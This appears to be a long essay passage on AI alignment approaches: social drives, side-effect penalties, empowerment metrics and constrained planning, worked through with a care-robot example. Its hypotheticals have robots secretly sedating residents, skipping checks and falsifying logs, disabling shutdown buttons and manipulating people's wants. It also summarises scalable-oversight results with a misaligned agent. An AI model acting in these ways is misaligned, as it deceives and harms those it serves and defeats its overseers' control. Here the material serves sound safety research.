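*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, July 2026) argues that Sympathy Reward by itself gives an agent the simple aim of increasing pleasure in the world and reducing displeasure. A powerful planner with that aim could build the drugged ward without misjudging anyone's feelings, or it could replace people with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

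People have the same motive in a weaker form. Byrnes thinks sympathy gives us some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink, and that it has led to lobotomies in the past. Approval Reward usually outweighs this motive, because most of us would be ashamed to do such a thing. A robot with only sympathy would put the sedative in Vera's coffee, but one that also took pride in respecting her would have a reason to serve the coffee as she ordered it.

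Another remedy is to make the agent care about what others want. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023) holds that people constantly simulate each other to get along, even when deciding who takes which end of a table. Kindness would then need only one more component, which makes it rewarding when the simulated person gets what she wants. If so, machines that understand instructions well already have most of the machinery, but they still need the extra component, a cost term that prediction alone doesn't supply. One reader objected that kindness may feel simple only because we don't notice the complicated circuitry behind it.

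### The wrong circle of concern

Sympathy can miss people it should include. Byrnes thinks the brain recognises a person by an innate set of cues, such as faces, gaits, speech and soft touch. A machine with similar detectors would pick up fewer cues from Otto, who can't speak and moves in a wheelchair, than from Vera. Even after recognising him as a person, it might class him as unimportant, or as doing well when he wasn't.

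Some of these errors are motivated. Another's suffering is unpleasant, and looking away, or deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or is really fine, is often easier than helping. Suppose Otto's groans cost the robot 6, easing his pain costs 3, and shutting his door costs 0.1. A robot whose cost depends on what it hears will shut the door. But if the cost depends on what the robot believes about Otto, shutting the door doesn't lower it, and the lowest-cost plan left may be to ease his pain. Reward from thought alone has this advantage, though a machine that can direct its own attention might still learn to avoid thinking about Otto.

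The opposite error is to care about things that have no welfare, such as teddy bears, and neglect those that do. People could also exploit the drive by exaggerating their feelings, as when a resident gets the robot's attention before Otto does by groaning loudly enough.

Byrnes would use ordinary machine-learning classifiers for faces and speech, and tune the machine to care about people and not animals. Animals would do well to the extent that people wanted them to, and he thinks people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice. Engineers could also choose whose approval the machine sought. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* warns of a risk in that option, which is that a machine might adopt the wishes of one person or group and impose them on everybody else.

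### Good conduct without a chance of being caught

Byrnes presents his other two worries as an argument between his own pessimistic and optimistic sides. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feels ashamed. A machine far more capable than people could devise lies that nobody would ever discover, so imagining discovery would no longer deter it. Worse, a machine that wanted admiration might brainwash people into admiring it.

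The optimist replies that Byrnes stays honest to protect his picture of himself as honest and correct, rather than from fear of discovery. Byrnes dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind it, and he contradicts people in public without much discomfort when he is sure he is right. People also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character without trying to brainwash those figures into liking them.

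The robot that could save 3 by skipping Otto's night check shows what is at stake. If P is the cost of skipping it to the robot's pride, the robot skips the check when

$$g > dF + P$$

with g the saving, d the chance of discovery and F the penalty, as before. A falsified log brings d close to zero, so everything depends on whether P stays above 3.

The pessimist doubts that it would, because people tend to start behaving badly when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. The pride learned by a critic of LeCun's kind could fade in a similar way. Suppose P starts at 8, emergencies sometimes force the robot to miss the check, and no cost ever follows. If each such night removes a quarter of the estimate, P falls to 6, 4.5, 3.4 and then 2.5, and from then on the robot skips the check by choice. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for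 thirty years and stayed fairly humble. He also suggests that if human decency needs occasional real disapproval, engineers might find the responsible mechanism and adjust it.

Byrnes concludes that motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they form in the right way. He expects a machine that learns its virtues from someone's approval to learn to make a good impression, just as one rewarded for smiles would come to want smiles. He has more hope for virtues that grow out of something the agent already enjoys. He traces his own honesty to a dislike of being confused. Similarly, a machine that enjoyed understanding things might come to admire people who explain them truthfully, and then take pride in being like them. He is unsure of the details, calls the plan convoluted and expects it to fail, but he likes the alternatives even less.

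### When outcomes crowd out virtues

An agent driven both to make everyone blissful and to follow society's norms might still end up putting people on drug drips, only more slowly. The pessimist imagines that it might gradually shift the norms towards accepting the drips, over many years, without ever breaking one.

The optimist answers that this treats the machine's virtues as short-sighted. A machine that cared about being a good influence would notice how it was changing people's norms and count that against its plans. The optimist adds that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, while a single powerful machine could look ahead. The pessimist complains that the optimist now wants a virtuous machine to ignore consequences when that is convenient and foresee them when it isn't. The optimist sees no contradiction, since a person can care about both how she acts today and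 what her life amounts to as a whole.

He then argues more generally that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would make the agent maximise bliss, while an extremely weak one would have no effect. Settings between these extremes should therefore let sympathy influence the agent without overriding everything else.

For example, suppose the robot can leave Vera alone, help her record number plates, or secretly sedate her. Let s be the strength of its sympathy.

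| Plan | Vera's joy | Robot's pride | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help with the number plates | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4s − 1 |
| Sedate her secretly | 10 | −6 | 1 | 10s − 7 |

The robot leaves Vera alone if s is below 0.25, helps her if s is between 0.25 and 1, and sedates her if s is higher. If the robot then discovers a drug that produces a joy of 100, the score for sedation becomes 100s − 7, and sedation is best for any s above 0.07. The two extremes still behave as the optimist described, but no value of s makes the robot help with the number plates. For any value to do so again, the shame of drugging Vera would have to exceed 24.

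The pessimist grants the optimist's argument but doesn't call it airtight, and Byrnes concludes that the problem is finding the right balance. The example suggests that this balance would have to hold for inventions that don't exist yet. The agent would be safer if its shame grew with the size of the violation, or if no reward could lead it to commit certain acts.

### Machine mothers

Hinton has repeatedly called for machines to have a maternal instinct, which is the best-known version of the idea that AI should care about us. A TechCentral.ie column quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", on the grounds that one can fire an assistant but not a mother. He uses a mother and her child as his model of a more capable being that serves the needs of a less capable one.

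The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. The TechCentral.ie column concludes that machines can at best simulate caring, which guarantees nothing once incentives change. *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with Thagard but sees a different problem, which is that simulated emotions, unlike real care, are often strategic.

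Human bonding with infants has a biological basis, but it is less automatic than the word "instinct" implies. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when she and her husband met their newborn grandson. National Geographic (2018) reports that her level rose by 63 per cent that evening. His rose by 26 per cent at first, and the increase reached 63 per cent after several days with the baby. These results come from only two people, but Futurism's *Mommy Issues* also cites research finding that mothers' bonds with their infants often develop over time.

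The lack of oxytocin is a weak objection to building helpful machines. Sanyal's agent gave up energy to feed its partner because of a number in its program. Whether it cared in any deeper sense is a separate question. The answer might reasonably matter to Vera, but it would not affect whether she got her water.

The point about strategy is stronger, but it applies only to robots that are kind as a means to something else. That excludes a robot with Otto's distress in its intrinsic cost. A better biological argument than Thagard's is that a machine would have to learn about human pain without ever having had anything like it. People understand each other partly because they have similar bodies, and Yoshida and Man's decoder worked because their agents had similar bodies too.

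Another problem with Hinton's comparison is that good mothers overrule small children, so an agent that saw adults as children might overrule Vera about the coffee. Children also can't fire their mother, which is reassuring only if she is a good mother.

### Who has chosen the values

All of these proposals require decisions about welfare, although none requires a theory of it. In Sanyal's one-step task, the agent leaves its partner hungry when λ is 0.90 and feeds it when λ is 0.95. Whoever chooses λ has to decide how much the agent should give up for someone else.

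The formula for the drive also affects whose distress counts most, though this is harder to see. In Yoshida and Man's row of five positions, the drive is the square of the energy, and a meal adds 0.1. Raising a partner from −0.8 to −0.7 lowers its drive by 0.15, while raising one from −0.2 to −0.1 lowers it by 0.03. An agent coupled equally to both would value the first meal five times as much. If the drive were the energy's distance from zero instead of its square, the two meals would count the same. Many people would agree that the worse-off should come first, but some would dispute by how much. Yoshida and Man were modelling energy balance and did not need to take a view on fairness, but an engineer who reused their formula in a nursing home would be deciding how much priority the worse-off residents get.

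Each type of drive also favours a particular account of welfare. Sympathy Reward counts pleasure and displeasure, which suits the felt-experience account. A drive to fulfil preferences suits the preference account, and coupling the agent's cost to someone's energy treats one item on a list of goods as the whole list. With Approval Reward, the agent has to learn the content, but it brings in the values of whoever's approval counts. Byrnes would deliberately design the machine to favour people over animals, a moral judgment that many people would reject.

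A social drive is therefore a short, incomplete specification of values. It fits the weakest reading of the question, which lets designers write anything except a theory of the good. It fails the stricter reading if an engineer sets the strength of the coupling by hand. Its main attraction is that a few numbers and a choice of whom to care about are much easier to write than an account of a good life. But the agent would fill in the rest from its own experience, and a small mistake in those numbers would affect everything it did for anyone.

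## Protecting people's options instead of defining their good

A robot that misjudges what is good for Vera does less lasting harm if she can still get what she wants afterwards. Some researchers therefore try to keep her options open instead of defining what is good for her. DeepMind Safety Research's *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* suggests that it may be hard to guarantee that an agent learns the right goal, but more feasible to keep that goal within reach. It expresses the hope that this could lead to "a minimalistic form of value alignment".

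### Penalties for side effects

An agent with orders to cross a room quickly has no reason to go round a vase if nobody mentioned vases. Designers can't list everything it mustn't break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty from the agent's reward instead:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

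Here s′ is the baseline state used for comparison, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. β should be large enough that the agent goes around the vase, but small enough that it will still break eggs to make an omelette.

Their choice for d is relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach the possible states x of the world:

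$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\left(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\right)$$

In the simplest case, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent N auxiliary reward functions. For each one, Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s. The agent then maximises

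$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent never pursues the auxiliary goals. It only avoids changing how well it could pursue them. Turner and colleagues generated these goals at random, reasoning that an action which affects many arbitrary goals probably also affects the one the designers should have specified.

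Suppose the robot has to carry tea across a hall marked out in squares. It gains 10 points for delivering the tea and loses 1 for each move. One short route goes through a vase. Another short route requires pushing a crate into a corner, where it permanently blocks the garden door. Avoiding both the vase and the crate takes two extra moves.

At the start, the robot can reach six situations. The vase may be intact or broken, and in either case the robot may be in the garden, in the hall with the door clear, or in the hall with the door blocked. Breaking the vase leaves three of the six reachable, and blocking the door leaves two. The auxiliary goals are to be in the hall, to be in the garden and to have an intact vase. Each is worth 1 for as long as the robot could achieve it.

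| Route | Reward before penalty | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 7 | 0.50β | 0.33λ |
| Pushing the crate | 7 | 0.67β | 0.33λ |
| Round both | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The robot goes round if β is above 4 or λ is above 6. Relative reachability counts the blocked door as worse damage because more situations depend on the door. Neither calculation includes what the vase or the garden means to Vera.

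### What the tests found

Turner and colleagues compared agents in five small grid worlds, in each of which an agent could fail in a different way. The two penalised agents in the table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

| Mistake to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
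| Disabling the off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back to break | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The off-switch result comes from counting gains as well as losses. An agent that escapes shutdown can do almost anything it otherwise couldn't, which is a large change in attainable utility. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it left the agent free to disable the switch.

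The choice of baseline explains why one agent undid its rescue of the vase and the other did not. The relative reachability agent compared the world with one in which it had never acted, where the vase had fallen off a conveyor belt and broken. It therefore kept receiving a penalty while the vase was intact, so it collected its reward for the rescue and put the vase back on the belt. The other agent avoided this by using a stepwise baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that step.

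Krakovna and colleagues later tried several baselines with both measures. With the stepwise baseline, both did well in all three of their main test worlds. In one of these, a hungry person waits at the end of a conveyor belt for a dish of sushi. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with either measure took the dish off the belt, because the person would have eaten it, which is irreversible.

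*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game in which small disturbances can create patterns that spread chaotically. Random auxiliary goals would have needed far too much training data, so the agent used a single auxiliary goal that a network had derived from random exploration. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, concludes that the method scales to complex environments.

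More recent designs change what the penalty measures. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that imagines the effects of an action and penalises only the average fall in its own value estimates. Judging by the off-switch test, such a penalty would give the agent no reason to accept shutdown.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which may be smaller AI models. They also adjust the penalty's strength during use:

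$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

In the simplest case, ℓ is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of violations that the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. If α is 5 per cent, one violation raises λ by as much as 19 safe steps lower it. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. On an altered set of programming tasks, weak overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. Violation rates stayed close to the target in both. But the rule works only if a person or another system can recognise a violation.

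### The trouble with "doing nothing"

The stepwise baseline never penalises inaction. If Otto starts choking, a robot that stands still incurs no penalty under this baseline, so any reason to help him has to come from the other terms in its cost function.

Inaction isn't always harmless either. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car along a winding road. If it stopped acting at any moment, the car would crash and spill the coffee inside, so measured against inaction, the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. Staying on the road would be a better baseline, but they find it hard to define such a baseline without knowing the task. In a nursing home, the equivalent would be the normal routine, and someone would have to decide which routines are normal. If Otto has had too little help for years, an agent that preserves his routine would continue the neglect.

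Flo, in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, points out a further trade-off: the stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo delayed harms along with the incentive to undo good work. Suppose the robot turns on Vera's bath and leaves the room. Ten minutes later, the bath will overflow if the robot does nothing, so the baseline includes the overflow and the robot incurs no penalty for allowing it. The planner could avoid this by predicting the flood before it turns on the tap, provided that its world model predicts far enough ahead.

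These penalties also protect the robot's abilities when they should protect Otto's. If the garden door is too narrow for the robot, blocking it would cut Otto off from his garden but leave the robot's own prospects unchanged, because the robot could never reach the garden.

### Measuring a person's power

Empowerment measures how much a person's choices can affect what happens. In its standard form, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, it is the channel capacity between her actions a and the states s′ that follow:

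$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(a;\,s')$$

The mutual information I is the number of bits that her action reveals about the outcome, and the maximum is over all the ways she might choose her action. If she can bring about any of k different outcomes with certainty, her empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> k.

If a room has two exits that lead to different places, Vera has log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit of empowerment there. In a second room with eight such exits, she has log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. If four of the eight open onto the same corridor, she can reach only five different places, and her empowerment falls to 2.3 bits. Empowerment also depends on control, so if Vera gets confused in the first room and takes the wrong exit 10 per cent of the time, hers falls from 1 bit to 0.53. A robot can raise her empowerment in the first room from 1 bit to 1.6 by unlocking a third exit, without knowing where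 she wants to go.

The drugged ward scores poorly under this objective. People strapped to beds can affect almost nothing, however blissful they are, so their empowerment is close to zero.

In 2022, Franzmeyer and colleagues proposed a related objective in which an agent tries to increase the number of states another agent can reach, for example by opening a door for it. In their simulations, these agents performed about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate.

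*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) notes that earlier methods were hard to scale and didn't necessarily help people achieve their goals. Its method, Empowerment via Successor Representations, learns features that summarise which states a person's current action is likely to lead to. The assistant then maximises the influence of the person's actions over those states. It needs neither a model of the person's reward nor a separate model of their behaviour, so it doesn't have to work out which of their choices are mistakes.

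### Power as the ability to reach one's goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear connection to achieving goals. They design an objective for a planner with a world model, which considers a wide range of goals a person might have and forms no belief about which she does have. For each possible goal g, the planner estimates C<sub>g</sub>, the chance that she would achieve g if she wanted it, with a discount for delay. Her power is

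$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where ζ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2. This exponent favours reliable options. Ignoring delay, two certain options give Vera 1 bit, while four options that each work half the time give her log<sub>2</sub>(4 × 0.25) = 0.

Since C depends on how people actually behave, having more options can make someone less powerful. Suppose Vera chooses dinner from a menu. The dish she wants is worth 1 to her and each of the others is worth 0, and she chooses by the noisy-choice formula with a carelessness of 0.5.

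| Dishes on the menu | Chance that she gets the one she wants | Her power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |

Heitzig and Potham prove that the best number of dishes to offer her is about (e<sup>1/β</sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is her carelessness. In this example, that is about six. A robot maximising channel capacity would offer her as many dishes as possible.

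By the same reasoning, the robot has a reason to check its orders. If a person issues the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, and the discount for delay is 1 per cent a step, the robot asks for confirmation once and then obeys. It also has a reason to commit openly to how it will respond, because people can plan better around a predictable robot.

The results on shutdown are less reassuring. In a simple model with one person, the robot usually leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently reduce what the person can do. It may also disable the pause button if pauses are likely enough or the person depends on it heavily enough. A robot designed to preserve human power can therefore block a decision that many people would consider theirs to make.

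This work is still mostly theory. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which proposes metrics of the same kind, also draws on a learning experiment in a grid world. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach and say that assessing it with real people is crucial.

### When one person's power costs another's

A key to Otto's room would give Vera more options and Otto less control over his own. Adding up everyone's bits would allow a large gain for her to outweigh a serious loss for him. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine individual powers as

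$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where h runs over the people affected and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, Vera at 3 bits and Otto at 1 bit give a total of 0.68. If both have 2 bits, the total is 1, so the robot prefers the equal split.

The formula is especially protective of a person's last choice. Suppose four residents, including Otto, have 1 bit of power each and ξ = 2. If Otto's power falls to zero, no gain to the other three can make up for it. If there were four others, a large enough gain to them could. Heitzig and Potham concede that this degree of protection might look extreme, and defend it by analogy with minimal individual rights.

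They derive these formulas by setting conditions and proving which functions satisfy them. Some of the conditions are moral claims, such as the claim that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. Many people would accept that claim and still disagree about ξ. They have not yet studied how far one person can control what another can do, which is what Vera's key would change.

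### What an option is worth

Suppose Vera can go to any of four rooms, one of which leads to the garden. The robot blocks that room and opens two broom cupboards. She now has five places to go, and her power rises from 2 bits to 2.3.

Krakovna and colleagues noticed a similar flaw in penalising any fall in empowerment. An agent could destroy a vase and put something else in its place, and total empowerment might not change. Relative reachability would count the loss because it compares particular states, but its basic form gives every state equal weight. They suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback.

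Heitzig and Potham could similarly weight the possible goals. They propose an agent might start with no view about a person's goals and gradually learn which are likely. The garden would then count for more than a cupboard, but the agent would again have to infer what Vera wants.

Even a useful option can be worth less to someone than simple help. Suppose the robot has time each evening either to unlock the library or to bring Vera tea. She would use the library one evening in twenty and gain 4 from each visit, an average of 0.2 per evening. The tea is worth 1 to her every evening, but it arrives whether or not she asks, so it gives her no new choice. An agent that maximises her power therefore unlocks the library, even though the tea would benefit her more on average.

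The case for protecting Vera's options is strongest when the agent might be wrong about what is good for her. If a robot mistakenly thinks she hates the garden but leaves the door open, she loses nothing she can't recover. Keeping her options open also respects her in a way that making her blissful doesn't, since she decides which options to use. But a person in constant pain may want relief more than additional options.

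### Byrnes on free will and manipulation

An agent could keep all of Vera's options open and still change what she wants. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, C is her chance of reaching a goal *if* she has it. If the robot persuades her to want only to sit in her chair, she may still be able to reach the garden in the model's terms, so her measured power need not fall. Heitzig and Potham warn that the robot might also give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would lead them to coordinate badly. They suggest penalizing any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot's own model predicts.

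Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that the difficulty goes deeper. People ordinarily think of someone's will as the start of a chain of causes. On that picture, a person is empowered when her will takes effect, and manipulated when the chain really starts in somebody else's will. If Bob lies to a man about what a button does, and the man presses it, we trace the result back to Bob.

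But wants have causes too, including hunger, upbringing and yesterday's conversation. The better an agent can predict how its actions change Vera's wants, the less use it has for the idea of an uncaused will. It then has no principled way to tell good advice from manipulation, because both change what she wants through causes it can foresee. Byrnes thinks attainable utility preservation relies on the same mistaken idea of an uncaused will. Limiting the agent's impact wouldn't separate advice from manipulation either, since honest advice can change a life as much as a lie can.

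He considers making the agent indifferent to what people end up wanting. This fits our intuitions quite well, but he doubts that such an agent could explain anything new and difficult. A good teacher cares whether the student understands, and what people understand affects what they want.

Jacob Cannell, whose *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) traces much of human value to a drive for empowerment, replied that manipulation might sometimes be the best way to increase people's long-term potential. He thinks any approach to alignment will have to face this trade-off. That is a fair point when comparing approaches, but it doesn't protect Vera from being manipulated.

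The best reply is that an agent doesn't need the mistaken idea of an uncaused will. One reader pointed out that control theory treats a system as having a goal if it keeps reducing an error towards zero, whatever caused it to do so. Another defined deception as causing false beliefs that lead someone to act for the deceiver's ends. Neither definition depends on an uncaused will, and the second covers the example of Bob and his button. Byrnes accepts that such concepts are well defined and overlap with our intuitions, but he doubts whether any of them separates good influence from bad when everything the agent says is true.

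Max Harms, another alignment researcher, offers a partial answer to that. He distinguishes changing someone's plans, as when you tell her that a shop is closed, from changing what she ultimately cares about, as intense stories about the suffering of pigs may do. An agent could be allowed to change people's plans but not what they ultimately care about. Byrnes softened his criticism of Harms's proposal in response, but he has no good idea how to give the kind of agent he studies a motive that depends on such an abstract distinction. Readers also suggest relying on people's own standards for how their minds should change. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they reject that way of acquiring a desire.

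These replies preserve much of this approach. The robot can measure whether Vera is able to get through a door, and it can avoid lying to her, without any theory of free will. But the replies don't provide a formula for acceptable persuasion, so the agent would have to learn the limits from people's judgments, which persuasion can shift. That problem is minor for a clumsy care robot but much more serious for an agent that can predict Vera's reaction to every sentence.

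### The judgments that remain

None of these objectives contains a theory of welfare, so they all fit the weakest reading of the question, though designers still have to decide what matters.

| Objective | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Relative reachability | The baseline, which states count as different, and the weight of the penalty |
| Attainable utility preservation | The baseline, how to choose the auxiliary goals, and the strength of the penalty |
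| Channel-capacity empowerment | Whose choices count, which outcomes count as different, and how far ahead to look |
| Heitzig and Potham's objective | Who counts as a person, which goals are possible, and how to weigh reliability, inequality, delay and risk |

The penalties require the smallest judgments, but they give an agent no reason to help anyone and must be paired with a separate task. Heitzig and Potham's objective could guide an agent by itself, but it includes a fairly detailed view of how to share power, with a separate number for each kind of trade-off.

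Every version of empowerment also assumes that a person's situation matters only for what it lets them do. A resident in a coma who will never wake can choose nothing, whether he is comfortable or in pain. If all possible goals count equally, his power is the same in both cases, so the robot would have no reason to give him morphine unless someone had added one.

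## Hard limits on what the planner may choose

Designers can forbid a robot to drop a resident in a coma even if they can't say what is good for him. LeCun's guardrails include such rules, for example not running people over. How firmly a rule holds depends on whether designers build it into the planner as a penalty or a constraint.

A penalty is one more term in the cost, so other terms can outweigh it. Suppose failing to deliver Vera's heart medicine in time costs 1,000, and the only route fast enough carries a 5 per cent risk that the robot knocks Otto over. If knocking someone over costs 10,000, the expected penalty is 500, so the robot takes that route. A constraint removes such plans before the planner compares costs, whatever their benefits.

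In LeCun's formula, every term in the intrinsic cost is weighted and added to a total, so a guardrail would have to be a penalty. Giving a violation infinite cost would turn the penalty into a constraint. But then even a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting somebody would make a plan infinitely bad, and any plan that involves moving near people carries some chance of hitting them.

Engineers therefore often set a small budget for harm. The planner solves

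$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{task}}(\hat s_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(\hat s_t)\right]\le b$$

where H measures harm and b is the budget. The usual way to solve this, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit back into a penalty, λ × (expected harm − b), but keeps adjusting the weight λ to the harm observed, much as Overman and Bayati's method does. With an ordinary penalty, designers fix how much benefit justifies a unit of harm. With a budget, they fix how much harm they will tolerate, and that amount stays the same when the robot discovers a more rewarding way to do damage.

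### An average can hide a disaster

Suppose a bruise counts as a harm of 1 and a broken hip as 100. The robot can do its night round slowly and bruise someone one night in 20, or do it fast and break someone's hip one night in 2,000.

| Rule | Slow round | Fast round |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm at most 0.1 a night | Allowed (0.05) | Allowed (0.05) |
| Chance of any harm at most 1% | Forbidden (5%) | Allowed (0.05%) |
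| No possible harm above 10 | Allowed (1) | Forbidden (100) |

A company with 100 robots on the fast round would break about 18 hips a year while staying within its average budget. The rule about the chance of harm forbids the wrong plan. Wang and colleagues warn that these kinds of limit are not interchangeable, and that a guarantee about averages or probabilities does not apply to any particular run.

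Designers could limit the chance of serious harm to one in 10,000, which would forbid the fast round. The world model would then have to distinguish a risk of one in 2,000 from one in 20,000, and few robots will have caused enough hip fractures to provide the training data for this.

### Planners with a safety budget

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) built agents of this kind in *SafeDreamer*, which cites LeCun's architecture as a forerunner. Their simulated robots drive to a target, push a box or press buttons. The robots incur a cost for entering marked danger zones or for touching vases, pillars or moving obstacles, none of which is a person.

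One version searches by repeated sampling, as V-JEPA 2's planner does. This version runs six rounds, each with 500 action sequences that reach 15 steps ahead. If enough sequences stay under the safety limit, the planner keeps the most rewarding of those. Otherwise, it keeps the ones with the lowest safety cost. The limit is therefore not absolute, because the robot still acts when no sequence seems safe.

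Another version trains a policy inside the world model. Across five tasks with camera input, it received about as much reward as an earlier constrained method and cut safety costs by 94.3 per cent. On a simulated racetrack, it scored 25.3 with a cost of 0.43 per run, while an agent without a safety limit scored 32.2 with a cost of 56.4.

Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2 for the camera tasks. Their learned cost model gave slightly positive estimates even in completely safe states, so with a limit of zero the planner might have found no acceptable plan.

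*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) replaces the fixed limit with a moving one. Its method, SPOWL, first trains a cautious policy. The planner then considers only plans that the world model rates at least as rewarding and at least as safe as that policy's average. If the resulting plan doesn't also beat the policy's next action on both reward and safety, the robot follows the policy. The table gives the task score and, after the slash, the safety cost per run, both after five million training steps.

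| Task | No safety limit | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach targets | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
| The same with more obstacles | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
| Press buttons among moving obstacles | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 |
| Four-legged "ant", reach targets | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 38.9 / 2.0 |

Staying safe lowered SPOWL's score only a little in the first task, but by more than two thirds in the third. SafeDreamer's zeros are weak evidence of safety, since an agent that makes no progress on its task seldom hits anything. SafeDreamer couldn't start collecting data in the ant task, because it needs runs longer than 16 steps and the ant's can end sooner.

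SPOWL's low figures also apply only to the trained agent. During training, its safety cost in the first task averaged 0.0133 per step, or about 66,500 in total over five million steps. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge the early violations as a limitation. A care robot would have to make those mistakes in simulation.

They also point out a problem with planning over short horizons. If each three-step plan may incur a cost of 1, a run of 200 steps can contain about 70 violations, because the allowance resets with every plan. Limiting the cost over Otto's whole day would require a running total or a critic that predicts later harm.

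### One collision, three possible causes

Wang and colleagues classify failures by where the first error arose. If the robot hits Otto's wheelchair despite a rule against hitting people, that error could have arisen in three places.

The designers may have left the hazard out of their rule. If the rule counts contact with bodies but not with wheelchairs, it allows the collision even when the planner predicts it perfectly. Or the rule may cover wheelchairs while the world model wrongly predicts that Otto will stop, so the planner underestimates the harm. Or the robot may carry out a sound plan badly. At one metre per second, a brake that acts 0.4 seconds late lets the robot travel another 40 centimetres, which is too far if the plan left a gap of 30 centimetres.

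The first failure needs a new rule, the second a better prediction and the third a wider margin. Engineers can't tell from the collision alone which failure occurred, so they need records of what the robot predicted, what it chose and what its motors did. SafeDreamer and SPOWL mainly address the second failure. Their low costs don't account for hazards that nobody included in the cost.

A guardrail can corrupt what the robot learns. Suppose the planner proposes to drive on, an emergency stop halts the robot, and the log pairs the proposal with the result, "Otto unharmed". A world model trained on that log will learn that driving on is harmless. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the proposed action from the executed action, which is the one the model needs in order to predict the physical world.

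### Proving that a plan is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three parts to give stronger assurance than testing can: a world model, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't. The planner can work in any way and pursue any objective, as long as its output passes the verifier.

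The verifier can check a plan against every behaviour in a set, so it doesn't need to predict exactly what people will do. Suppose Otto's wheelchair can move at up to one metre per second in any direction, and the robot needs 0.6 seconds and 40 centimetres to stop. If the robot always stays at least a metre away, it can stop before they touch, whichever way he moves, but it can't hand him a glass of water.

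The proof is only as good as the world model. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that passes is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

An error rate of one in 1,000 per step guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. A rate of one in 100,000 guarantees a 99 per cent chance. LeCun's learned world model would rank only one level above having no explicit model on their scale, because people can't inspect its assumptions.

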